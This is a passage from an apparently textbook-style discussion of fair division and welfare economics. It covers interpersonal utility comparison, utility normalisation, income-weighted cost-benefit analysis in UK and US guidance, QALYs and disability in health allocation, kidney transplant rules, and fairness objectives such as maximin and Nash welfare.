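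The function's shape is also open to doubt. Karni and Weymark describe Sen's objection, which Weymark later formalised, that choices between gambles reveal only how a person ranks the gambles. They don't prove that √y, rather than some other increasing function of it, measures how well off Ben is. If his well-being were y, the square of √y, he would make the same choices, but the planner would give the entire unit to Ana.

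### Can anyone compare two people's utilities?

The objection to maximising the sum depends on Ana's advantage being real, so its first premise was that a planner can compare her utility with Ben's. Even Bentham had doubts about such comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes him as likening the addition of different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears.

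Robbins (1932) makes the best-known attack on such comparisons in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, where he criticises the argument that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor must raise total utility. If we disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, he writes, we can ask A or watch what A does. But suppose A has an income of £1,000 and B has £2,000, and each claims to get more satisfaction at the margin than the other. We can't settle this by asking them, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. If a member of a high caste told us that his people got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste did, we could call the claim hateful but couldn't refute it. Edgeworth's remarks about heredity show that this worry was realistic.

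Robbins thought it convenient and defensible to assume that people are equally capable of satisfaction, but he considered this a moral assumption that economists should not present as science. If he is right, nobody can establish that Ana is the high-utility participant, so the objection fails. The reply that the sum favours the poor because they gain more from an extra hundred pounds fails for the same reason. Ben could still complain that he has a quarter as much of the good as Ana, because anyone can measure that.

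Harsanyi thought that we could compare utilities by imagining ourselves in other people's positions, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. Suppose an observer has an equal chance of becoming Ana or Ben. The observer is indifferent between being Ana with a quarter of the unit and being Ben with all of it, and thinks that having none would be equally bad for both. These judgements would imply that Ana's function is twice Ben's. Harsanyi assumed that all such observers would make the same judgements. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, note that this assumption has attracted a lot of criticism. If observers disagree, Ben's share depends on which observer's judgements the planner uses.

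Sen's defence requires much less. He points out that we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without being able to match everyone's utilities exactly. Similarly, the planner dividing the unit between Ana and Ben may know only a range for the number by which to multiply √y. If that number lies between 1 and 1.5, maximising the sum gives Ben between 0.2 and 0.36 of the unit. Ana gets the larger share throughout that range, so the objection still holds. If the number could be anywhere from 1 to 3, Ben's share could range from 0.2 to 0.69, and the planner couldn't tell which of them would get more.

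Sen's position seems more reasonable than complete scepticism or Harsanyi's view that observers would agree. It also suggests that the objection is strongest when a planner deals with needs. Moulin counts the distance to a facility, or the vitamins a person gets from fruit, as largely objective facts, unlike a taste for cake.

### Putting everyone on a common scale

Someone who shares Robbins's doubts but still wants to add utilities can choose a common scale by convention, usually by assigning 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Adding utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a certain set of conditions. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of those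 conditions.

Ana's utility ranges from 0 to 2, so the planner divides it by 2 and gets √x. Ben's already ranges from 0 to 1. The two functions are now identical, and giving each person half maximises the sum. Recording Ben's utility as 4√y would make no difference, because the planner would divide it by 4.

Karni and Weymark defend the convention with a principle of impartiality. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the difference between the options' utilities on the 0–1 scale. Under their principle, if Ana prefers one of two options as strongly as Ben prefers the other, and everyone else is indifferent, the planner should be indifferent too. They acknowledge that this measure treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ, and they follow Robbins in defending it on ethical grounds.

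One objection, which goes back to Arrow, is that options nobody chooses can affect the result. Suppose a new option would give Ben four units and Ana none. Ben's best outcome is now worth 2 on his original scale, so the planner divides his utility function by 2 and gives him a fifth of the original unit instead of half. The planner still rejects the new option, which scores 1 compared with 1.12 for dividing the unit, but its availability has reduced Ben's share by three-fifths. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that this kind of dependence affects every Pareto-respecting normalisation that doesn't make one participant a dictator.

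Fleurbaey and Zuber list other problems. If a rich person and a poor person are gambling over a dollar, scaling their utilities to the stakes makes the dollar matter equally to both. Someone whose consumption has no limit may also have no best outcome to set at 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber instead propose scaling utilities so that everyone has the same marginal utility at the poverty line. As long as people are averse to risk, anyone below the line then has a stronger claim to extra money than anyone above it. Ana and Ben would again get half each, since their functions have the same shape.

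Range normalisation also sets each person's scale using only their best and worst outcomes. Suppose two friends are choosing one of ten films. The first likes five and dislikes five. The second loves one, hates one and is lukewarm about the other eight, which fall halfway between. The first dislikes the film that the second loves, so it totals 1 on the 0–1 scale, whereas a film that the first likes and the second is lukewarm about totals 1.5. The second friend's favourite loses because the one film they hate sets the bottom of their scale, which raises their lukewarm films to 0.5.

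Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, recommend giving everyone an equal say by equalising the variance of their utilities, a measure of how widely each person's utilities are spread across all the options. They mainly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories, but they also propose the method for people. With equal variances, the second friend's favourite film scores 4.47 and the compromise film 4.24, so the favourite wins.

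Variance is a problematic measure because it depends on which options are listed and how much weight each has. If the cinema added ten films that the first friend was evenly divided over and the second was lukewarm about, the second friend's utilities would have a smaller variance, and their love of one film would count for even more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by how likely the decision-maker initially thought each was to come up, but that makes the comparison between two people depend on somebody's expectations. They also show that a planner who recalculates the scale for every decision can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Using one scale for all decisions avoids this and lets a dollar matter less to the rich gambler, but a planner would rarely know enough to calculate that scale.

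Normalising by the mean needs simpler information. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *On the fair division of a random object*, divide each person's utility by its average, so an object might be worth 40% more than usual to one person and 20% more to another. This requires a meaningful zero, which utilities constructed from gambles lack. It also doesn't ensure a fair result. In their example, a manager assigns repair jobs to two workers who want as little work as possible and dislike the average job equally. The manager minimises the total burden by giving one worker three-quarters of the jobs, because he minds those jobs somewhat less than his colleague does. His expected burden is 2.75 and his colleague's is 0.25, although tossing a coin for each job would give them 2 each. Bogomolnaia and colleagues therefore add a rule that nobody may do worse than under an equal split.

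In 1970 Sen mentioned another version, which equalises the gap between each person's worst outcome and their average, to show that the 0–1 scale was not the only even-handed choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that this treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one person loves a single film out of ten, another hates a single film, and each is indifferent between the other nine. The first person's preference then counts nine times as much as the second's.

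All these methods can erase real differences along with spurious ones. When Ben was in severe pain, his function was 4√y − 3 and maximising the sum gave him four-fifths of the painkiller. On the 0–1 scale his function becomes √y, the same as Ana's, so he gets half and she gets the other half, although her discomfort is mild. If Ben's function is √y to begin with, normalising raises his share from a fifth to a half, whether the cause is an illness or a taste for wine.

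How serious this is depends on the reason for normalising, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three. First, a planner might believe that people's best and worst outcomes are equally good and bad, which is plainly false of Ben's pain and Ana's. Second, the planner might accept that the differences are real but think it unfair for a utility monster to dominate every decision. The 0–1 scale would limit the monster's influence, but it also cuts the painkiller's benefit to Ben to a quarter of its size, while only halving Ana's. Third, the planner might think that there is no fact about how their utilities compare. In that case normalising doesn't understate Ben's need relative to Ana's, because there is no fact about whose need is greater, but the planner can no longer claim that Ana gets more utility than Ben from the same share.

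## Adding up money and adding up healthy years

Governments can't measure Ana's and Ben's utility any better than our planner can, so they add up something easier to estimate. When they assess a road, a flood defence or a limit on pollution, they usually add up money. When they decide which medical treatments to fund, many add up years of life, adjusted for how healthy the patient would be. Both methods can shortchange people. The money sum gives less weight to poor people because they can't pay much for what they need, and the health sum gives less weight to people who would still be disabled or ill after treatment.

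### Willingness to pay and the Kaldor–Hicks test

A person's *willingness to pay* for something is the most money they would give up to have it. If they pay less than that, the difference is their *consumer surplus*, like the bicycle buyer's $40. In cost-benefit analysis, officials add up what everyone who gains from a project would pay for it, then subtract the costs, including the losses of anyone the project harms.

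Market prices give a first estimate of these amounts. For things that have no price, *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, recommends indirect methods. Analysts can compare house prices near parks with those elsewhere, or work out what visitors spend to reach a free beauty spot. They can also ask people what they would pay, but only where there is no good evidence from behaviour, because the answers are often biased or inconsistent.

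The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks published the test behind this kind of sum in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid. The test appealed to economists who shared Robbins's doubts about comparing utilities, because it seemed to let them recommend policies that made some people worse off without saying whose utility mattered more.

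Suppose Ana has an income of £80,000 and Ben has £20,000, and a council has one spare heater. Each gets utility ln(m) from an income of m pounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. The heater would add 0.01 to Ana's utility and 0.03 to Ben's, because Ben has bad lungs and a damp flat. The most that either would pay is the price p at which having the heater and less money is exactly as good as not having it:

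ln(m − p) + gain = ln(m), so p = m(1 − e^(−gain))

This comes to £796 for Ana and £591 for Ben. Ana would win an auction for the heater, and giving it to her also produces the larger surplus, although Ben would benefit three times as much.

If the heater were already in Ben's flat, moving it to Ana would still pass the Kaldor–Hicks test. Ben would need about £609 to make up for losing it, so Ana could pay him £700 and both would be better off. Ben would have no complaint if she paid, but the move passes the test whether or not she does. Without the payment, he loses 0.03 of utility so that she can gain 0.01.

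The test does compare people, though it appears not to. An extra pound adds about 1/m to utility, so it adds four times as much to Ben's utility as to Ana's. Ana would therefore pay four times as many pounds as Ben for the same small gain in utility. An official who counts every pound equally gives Ana's utility four times the weight of Ben's.

In the main example, Ben got less utility from the good than Ana did. Here he gets more from the heater than she does, so a planner maximising total utility would give it to him. He loses because the official added up money instead. Much of the criticism of cost-benefit analysis is of this kind, and utilitarians can agree with it.

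### Weights for income

Officials can correct for income by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a *distributional weight*:

weight = (average income / own income)^η

The exponent η (eta) describes how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's income halves what another pound is worth to them. If η is 2, doubling their income cuts that value to a quarter. Setting η to 0 gives everybody a weight of 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

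| Income compared with the average | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4 | 6.06 | 6.96 | 16 |
| Half | 2 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 4 |
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Four times | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

If average income is £40,000, Ben has half the average and Ana has double. When η is 1, Ben's £591 counts as £1,182 and Ana's £796 as £398. Ben's figure is almost three times Ana's, which matches their gains in utility because a logarithmic utility function implies an η of 1. Ben would get the heater with any η above about 0.21.

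*Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting and Social Discounting*, which pools estimates from the United States and Britain, notes considerable uncertainty about the value of η despite many attempts to measure it. The choice of η matters most for the very poor. In the table, the weight for someone with a quarter of the average income ranges from 4 to 16. The uncertainty does not change the decision about the heater.

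These weights convert pounds into rough units of utility, which the official then adds up. This brings cost-benefit analysis closer to what a utilitarian wants, but doesn't turn it into a fairness objective. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not...*, points out that the weights assume everyone has the same utility function. Sen's disabled person, who gets half as much utility as the pleasure-wizard from any given income, would receive the same weight if the two earned the same.

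### What British and American officials must do

British guidance includes the weights but doesn't rely on them. Under the 2026 edition of the manual, analysts first adjust household incomes for household size, since £30,000 goes further for one person than for a family of four. They then compare the affected group's median income with the national median and set η at 1.3, a figure the UK government bases on a review of international evidence. They must show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. If a proposal has only minor effects on distribution, they need only describe those effects briefly.

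Under the manual, officials should also not reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio (the monetary benefits divided by the costs) falls below some threshold. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) recounts that regional leaders had argued for years that the guidance held back public investment outside London and the south-east. Valuing benefits by willingness to pay gives this complaint some support, since people in richer places will pay more for the same improvement. Ministers can now prefer an option with a lower ratio because of who benefits, but they must decide for themselves how much that should count.

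Weights are harder to apply when gains pass from the people who first receive them to others. If a new bus route makes a poor district more convenient, landlords may raise rents. An analyst who weights the gains by passengers' incomes would then overstate how much poor people keep. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how gains pass into other markets in this way.

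The United States adopted similar weights in November 2023 and abandoned them soon afterwards. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, introduced them in a revision of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), agencies could weight benefits and costs by income, with η at 1.4, and could treat the weighted figure as their main estimate unless the unweighted one was more informative. They still had to report the unweighted figure, and they decided case by case whether to analyse how benefits and costs were distributed at all.

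The revision covered proposed rules from March 2024 and the remaining final rules from January 2025. At the end of that month, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, which OMB did in February, according to Febrizio and colleagues. In April, OMB's director, Vought, also revoked the companion guidance for federal programmes, which contained the same weights, and restored the 1992 text, effective immediately (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

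Viscusi had predicted that a Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop the weights. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing them. Viscusi's calculations show how strong the weights were. In the table, median household income is $75,000 and each household is assumed to own a house worth one year's income.

| Household income and market value of house | Weight | Weighted value of house |
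|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 4.66 | $116,400 |
| $50,000 | 1.76 | $88,200 |
| $75,000 | 1.00 | $75,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.25 | $50,600 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.03 | $27,000 |

An agency using these weights could spend up to $116,400 of an average household's money to save a house worth $25,000. Viscusi objects that everyone would do better if the agency didn't save the house and gave the owner $70,700 instead. The owner would be $45,700 better off than with the house, and the people paying would save the same amount.

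The cash payment is clearly better, and a weighted analysis that included it would choose it, because it gives the owner more and costs other people less. The objection applies when an agency compares only flood defences and has no power to hand out money. The agency must then choose between an expensive way of helping poor households and no help at all, unless some other part of government will pay the households.

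Supporters of weights reply that leaving them out isn't neutral. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) describes ordinary analysis as biased against people on low incomes, because a dollar is worth more to them. The heater example shows this bias. Anyone who uses weights has to choose a number for η, but counting every dollar equally is also a choice, and officials can easily forget that they have made it.

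### Should taxes do the redistributing?

Viscusi's cash payment is an instance of the general reply that governments should choose whatever policy produces the largest surplus and use the tax system to help the poor. *The Efficiency of the Legal System Versus the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1993) gives the standard argument for this. Income tax discourages work, but Kaplow and Shavell argue that trying to spread the burden by also tilting other laws towards the poor makes things worse.

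Suppose courts make richer people pay more than the harm they cause in accidents, so that every extra £1,000 a person earns adds £10 to the damages they can expect to pay. This discourages work just as much as a 1% income tax. It also leads rich people to spend too much on avoiding accidents. If the government instead sets damages equal to the harm and adds a 1% income tax, people have the same reason to work but no longer overspend on precautions. The government can share out the savings so that everyone is better off.

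The argument works well for the heater. If the government first moved about £5,200 a year from Ana to Ben, he would have roughly £25,200 and could outbid her. The council could then sell the heater to the highest bidder, and it would go to Ben, who needs it more. Subsidising Ben's heater would achieve the same result for that one purchase, but the transfer lets him decide what he needs most.

However, the argument compares two complete packages, and officials usually control only one part of a package. If the council auctions the heater and Parliament leaves taxes alone, Ana gets it and Ben gets nothing. Saying that Parliament could have compensated him applies the Kaldor–Hicks test again. Any income tax would also treat Ben and Ana the same if they earned the same amount, even if he needed heat much more.

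In the United States, White House rules on cost-benefit analysis also cover regulations about taxes and benefits. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who object that the analysis required for these regulations "ignores the distributional and fiscal goals that motivate them". Somebody who wants taxes to do all the redistributing has good reason to agree. On that view, officials can ignore distribution when they assess a flood defence because the tax system will deal with it, so they have to consider distribution when they assess the tax system.

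### Markets that should give up some surplus

The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives rent controls and housing subsidies as examples of how governments intervene in single markets when broader redistribution falls short. Economists have traditionally disliked such measures because they reduce the surplus. In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) worked out when a planner should accept that loss.

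In their model, buyers and sellers trade an indivisible object. People differ in how much they value the object and in how much an extra pound is worth to them, and the planner can't observe either. The planner wants to maximise total utility, but the rules must give people no reason to misrepresent themselves, and the number of objects bought must equal the number sold. Letting the market set the price isn't always best, and the best alternative depends on where the inequality lies.

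When one side of the market is much poorer than the other, the best design works like a tax. Buyers pay more than sellers receive, and the planner gives the difference to the poorer side in equal lump sums. To see why this can be worthwhile, suppose 100 sellers each own one object, with reservation prices spread evenly from £0 to £100, and 100 buyers have valuations spread over the same range.

| | Trades | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' surplus, with lump sums | Total surplus |
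|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of £50 | 50 | £1,250 | £1,250 | £2,500 |
| Buyers pay £60, sellers receive £40 | 40 | £800 | £1,600 | £2,400 |

The gap between the prices prevents ten trades and destroys £100 of surplus, leaving the sellers as a group £350 better off and the buyers £450 worse off. Total utility rises if a pound is worth at least 1.3 times as much to a typical seller as to a typical buyer. A very small gap destroys hardly any surplus, because both sides would have gained almost nothing from the trades it prevents. Even a modest difference in wealth between the two sides therefore justifies some departure from the market price.

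When the inequality is within one side of the market, a lump sum to that side helps its richer members as much as its poorer ones. Dworczak and colleagues find that the planner may then do best to control the price, even though more people will want to trade than can. Someone who will sell a possession for very little is more likely to be short of cash than someone who holds out for a high price. If the planner sets the sellers' price above the market level and chooses at random among those who want to sell, those chosen get more money, and many of them are poor. The drawback is that some people who value their objects highly sell them, while others who value theirs less can't.

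This doesn't refute Kaplow and Shavell, because in the 2018 version of the paper, Dworczak and colleagues present market rules as a response when wider policy has failed to deal with inequality. Their planner also maximises total utility, so the disagreement with surplus maximisation is again about whether a pound is worth the same to everyone. The result doesn't justify price controls in general. Where inequality is slight, or the tax system already deals with it, the planner would give up surplus for little or no benefit.

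### From money to healthy years

Few governments apply willingness to pay consistently when lives are at stake. Rich people will pay more than poor people to reduce their risk of dying, so an agency that followed the method strictly would spend more on protecting the rich. American agencies generally use a single value for everybody. This affects a large part of the money sum, because reductions in the risk of death are the main benefit of federal regulation, as Viscusi notes. The 2023 guidance also exempted these reductions from its income weights.

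Health services often replace money with the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. One year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poorer health usually counts as something in between. Researchers set these weights mainly by asking members of the public to imagine different states of health. If people think ten years with a condition are as good as seven in full health, each year with the condition has a weight of 0.7. States that people consider worse than being dead have negative weights.

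This calculation doesn't use income directly. The UK government discounts future health benefits at 1.5% a year instead of the usual 3.5%, on the grounds that an extra year of life won't be worth less to people when they are richer. But the quality weights create a different group of low-utility participants.

Suppose Ana and Ben both have a fatal infection, and the hospital has one dose of a drug that would give either of them ten more years. Ana would live those years in full health. Ben has a disability that the drug wouldn't affect, so his years would have a quality weight of 0.7.

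| Treatment | Calculation | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years for Ana | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Ten more years for Ben | 10 × 0.7 | 7 |
| Curing Ben's disability for 40 years | 40 × (1 − 0.7) | 12 |

A hospital that maximises QALYs gives the dose to Ana. As with the straight-line utility functions earlier, any difference is enough, so Ben would lose the dose even with a quality weight of 0.99. In the 1980s the philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy", because Ben's disability is one misfortune and losing the dose because of it is another.

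The third row comes from a different decision, in which Ben doesn't have the infection and the hospital could cure his disability. Curing it would produce more QALYs than saving Ana, because someone in poor health has more room to improve. The method therefore favours disabled people when a treatment would improve their health and counts against them when it would only keep them alive.

Raising the quality weight can't remove the problem. Many disabled people rate their own lives higher than the public does, and Barnes's criticism of the idea of adaptive preferences gives a reason to believe them. But if the weight is w, ten more years for Ben are worth 10w and the cure is worth 40(1 − w), so a higher weight makes the cure worth less. At a weight of 0.9, saving Ben's life would score 9 and curing him would score 4. At a weight of 1, saving his life would count as much as saving Ana's, but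 the cure would count for nothing. An analyst can avoid this by counting all added years equally while still using quality weights for improvements in health, but then the score is no longer a single sum of healthy years. If a drug both prolonged Ben's life and cured him, the score would leave out the benefit of making those extra years healthier.

Maximising the sum also takes no account of how badly off patients are to begin with, just as it took no account of Ben's ache. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) gives a small model of the hospital's decision. Patient i will have aᵢ QALYs without treatment and aᵢ + bᵢ with it, and treatment costs cᵢ out of a fixed budget. A planner who maximises the total can ignore every aᵢ. If two treatments cost the same, a patient who would go from 20 QALYs to 23 has priority over one who would go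 from 1 to 3.

### Oregon, federal law and NICE

The best-known public dispute over these weights took place in Oregon. In 1989 the state planned to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everybody below the poverty line by ranking treatments and paying only for those above a cut-off. A 1990 draft ranking, based on cost-effectiveness, put capping teeth slightly above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. Capping a tooth does little for each patient, but it is so cheap that the same money produces more total benefit. Oregon abandoned that draft and gave more priority to saving lives.

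The state needed federal approval, and in August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. Oregon had used a telephone survey about quality of life to help rank the treatments. Sullivan's department concluded that the list undervalued the lives of disabled people and so conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the survey data and won approval in 1993. Critics of the dental ranking had objected that small gains to many people outweighed large gains to a few. Federal officials objected instead to how Oregon had valued the gains, and a list could have either problem without the other.

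Congress and the health department have since restricted such measures. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate drug prices but barred it from using research in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as less valuable. A 2024 rule from the health department prohibited organisations that receive its funds from denying disabled people treatment, or offering it on worse terms, by using measures that give less value to their added years of life.

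These limits mostly concern life extension, where the complaint about QALYs is strongest, and they leave other uses open. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 mentioned QALYs as one way to put a monetary value on health effects. The 2003 version, now back in force, discusses their advantages and drawbacks, as Febrizio and colleagues describe.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, still uses QALYs, but in 2022 it began weighting some of them by the severity of the disease. To measure severity, it compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current treatment with those that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect.

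| QALYs that patients lose to the disease | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 12, and less than 85% of the total | 1 |
| At least 12, or at least 85% | 1.2 |
| At least 18, or at least 95% | 1.7 |

Suppose patients could have expected 20 QALYs without a disease but can expect only 1.5 with it. They lose 18.5, so a drug that gives them one more QALY counts as giving them 1.7. If another disease reduces the expected total from 20 to 12, patients lose 8, or 40%, and a QALY gained counts as 1.

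NICE's method gives some priority to people who are badly off, which the plain sum doesn't. In the triage model, this makes the decision depend on aᵢ again. But it doesn't resolve Ben's complaint, because NICE sets the weight by disease and Ana has the same disease. With a weight of 1.7, Ana would score 17 and Ben 11.9, so the hospital would still prefer Ana.

NICE assesses treatments for whole groups of patients rather than choosing between individuals like Ana and Ben, but the same problem arises when everyone in the group is disabled. A drug that gives ten more years to people with a disabling genetic disease may count as only 7 QALYs, which lowers the price at which NICE would consider it good value. The severity weight may make up for this, but only because patients also lose many healthy years to the disease.

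### Who should get a kidney?

Transplant services do have to choose between individuals, because a kidney from a dead donor can go to only one of the people waiting. In the United States, a points system ranks them, and for many years it relied heavily on waiting time. In the 2000s, the national transplant network considered ranking patients by *life years from transplant*, the extra years each could expect from a new kidney. This measure counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant.

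For instance, if a year on dialysis counts as 0.8 of a year with a transplant, a young patient who could expect fifteen years with a transplant and eight on dialysis would gain 15 − 6.4 = 8.6 years. An older patient who could expect eight years with a transplant and five on dialysis would gain 8 − 4 = 4. Ranking patients by this gain would produce more years of life from the same number of kidneys, but older people, and people whose other illnesses shorten their lives, would often lose out however long they had waited.

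The network didn't adopt the proposal. Under the system that began in December 2014, the fifth of adult patients with the longest expected survival after a transplant had priority for the best fifth of kidneys. Officials estimated survival from a patient's age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. Waiting time remained the main consideration for most other patients.

A utilitarian would find this compromise odd, because it rewards long survival after a transplant whether or not the transplant is responsible for it. A patient who could expect twenty years with a new kidney and sixteen on dialysis would rank above one who could expect fifteen and five, although the transplant would give the first patient four extra years and the second ten. The 2014 system therefore gave up some total benefit without helping the patients who were worst off on dialysis.

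In *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis (2013) proposed a method intended to combine the two aims better. Policymakers choose fairness constraints, such as a minimum share of transplants for each age group, and the method finds a points formula that comes close to the largest total gain in life years while meeting those constraints. The researchers tested the formulas with the same data and simulation tools that American policymakers used.

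One test kept the ranking criteria and fairness constraints of a formula that policymakers had recently proposed and changed only how the formula combined the criteria. This increased the gain in life years by 8%. Other tests relaxed some of the constraints, which increased the gain by as much as 30%.

The 8% shows that policymakers could have gained more years of life from the same kidneys while keeping the same guarantees for each group, although some patients would have lost their places to others. Reaching the larger figure would mean giving some groups fewer transplants than the constraints had guaranteed them. A planner should therefore check how much of a shortfall in the total a better formula could recover before blaming fairness for it.

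## Fairness objectives and the outcome each one selects

A planner who thinks a fifth of the unit is too little for Ben can choose another point on the Pareto frontier by maximising something other than the sum. The table shows the outcome each of the best-known alternatives selects, where u_A is Ana's utility and u_B is Ben's.

| Objective | What the planner makes as large as possible | Ana's share | Ben's share | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
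|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | u_A + u_B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.789 | 0.447 |
| Nash welfare (α = 1) | u_A × u_B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the fraction of their best possible utility that both receive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| Alpha-fairness with α = 2 | −1/u_A − 1/u_B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.243 | 0.783 |
| Maximin | the lower of u_A and u_B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.894 | 0.894 |

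All these divisions use up the whole unit, so all are Pareto efficient. They differ in how much of Ana's utility the planner will give up to raise Ben's.

### Maximin and leximin

Under maximin, the planner raises the lowest utility as far as possible. The idea is that one person may have more than another only if the person with less would otherwise be even worse off. Rawls defended a similar principle, but Chen and Hooker note that he meant it for designing social institutions and for goods that any rational person would want, not for utility in general.

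The planner can always help whoever has less utility, Ana or Ben, by giving that person more of the good. The best division therefore makes their utilities equal, giving Ana 0.2 of the unit and Ben 0.8.

Maximin sometimes produces a tie. In the office where five people must choose one of six music programmes, no programme pleases both person 1 and person 5, and each of them has a utility of 0 with a programme that doesn't please them. The lowest utility is therefore 0 under every programme. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. Moulin shows that leximin selects the programme that pleases persons 2, 3 and 5, which gives utilities of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 6. The programmes with the highest total give 0, 1, 1, 6 and 10.

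One attraction of maximin is that, if the planner can equalise utilities without waste, any change in circumstances makes everyone better off or everyone worse off. Moulin contrasts this with the other rules using an example in which two people each divide 20 hours between growing corn and leisure. Each person's utility is the units of corn they eat or their hours of leisure, whichever is smaller. At first both grow one unit of corn an hour, and treating them equally gives each a utility of 10. Then one becomes twice as productive.

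| Objective | Utility of the more productive person | Utility of the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.7 | 20 |
| Nash welfare | 10 | 15 |
| Maximin | 12 | 12 |

Each hour of leisure for the productive person now means two fewer units of corn, so a planner who maximises the sum makes that person do all the work. Moulin calls this the "slavery of the talented". Under Nash welfare the productive person gains nothing from the new skill, and only maximin makes both people better off.

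The main objection to maximin is that it sets no limit on how much the planner may give one person. Suppose 100 people share 1,000 units of medical care. Ninety-nine of them gain one unit of utility from each unit of care, but the other has an incurable illness and gains only a thousandth as much. To equalise their utilities, as maximin requires here, the planner must give the ill person 910 units, which leaves everyone with a utility of 0.91. The other 99 would have had about 10 each if they had shared all the care among themselves. Chen and Hooker derive the general formula behind this example and observe that the harder someone is to help, the closer maximin brings everyone else to that person's level.

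Even with a limit on what one person may receive, plain maximin can still leave care unused. If the ill person can have at most 100 units, their utility is 0.1, and the planner can satisfy maximin by holding everyone else at 0.1 and leaving 890 units unused. Under leximin, the planner would share out those units and raise the others to about 9.1, but without the limit, the ill person would still receive nine-tenths of the care.

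### Nash welfare

A planner who maximises Nash welfare makes a small change if it raises one person's utility by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. When Ana and Ben each have half the unit, moving a small amount from Ben to Ana raises her utility by the same percentage as it lowers his, so the planner keeps the equal split. Engineers who use this rule to share bandwidth or time traffic lights call it proportional fairness.

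The rule comes from the theory of bargaining. John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), considered two people who can both gain by reaching an agreement. The utilities they would have without one are the *disagreement point*, and the rule maximises the product of their gains above it. For Ana and Ben this point has been zero so far, because neither gets any of the good if they fail to agree. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, lists the four conditions that lead to this rule and no other:

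- **Pareto efficiency.** The two people choose an outcome on the Pareto frontier.
- **Symmetry.** If their positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility function makes no difference to the outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing outcomes that they would not have chosen makes no difference either.

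Three of these are enough to determine Ana and Ben's shares. Scale invariance lets us divide Ana's utility by 2, which makes her function the same as Ben's. Symmetry then requires equal shares, and efficiency requires them to use up the whole unit, so each gets half.

The condition about irrelevant alternatives covers problems that no change of units can make symmetric. We can choose units so that the outcome with the largest product of gains gives each person a gain of 1. If the two people can also take turns or draw lots between outcomes, no feasible outcome has gains that add up to more than 2. A larger problem in which every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less is available would be symmetric, so they would choose a gain of 1 each. That outcome is also available in the real problem, so the condition requires them to choose it there too.

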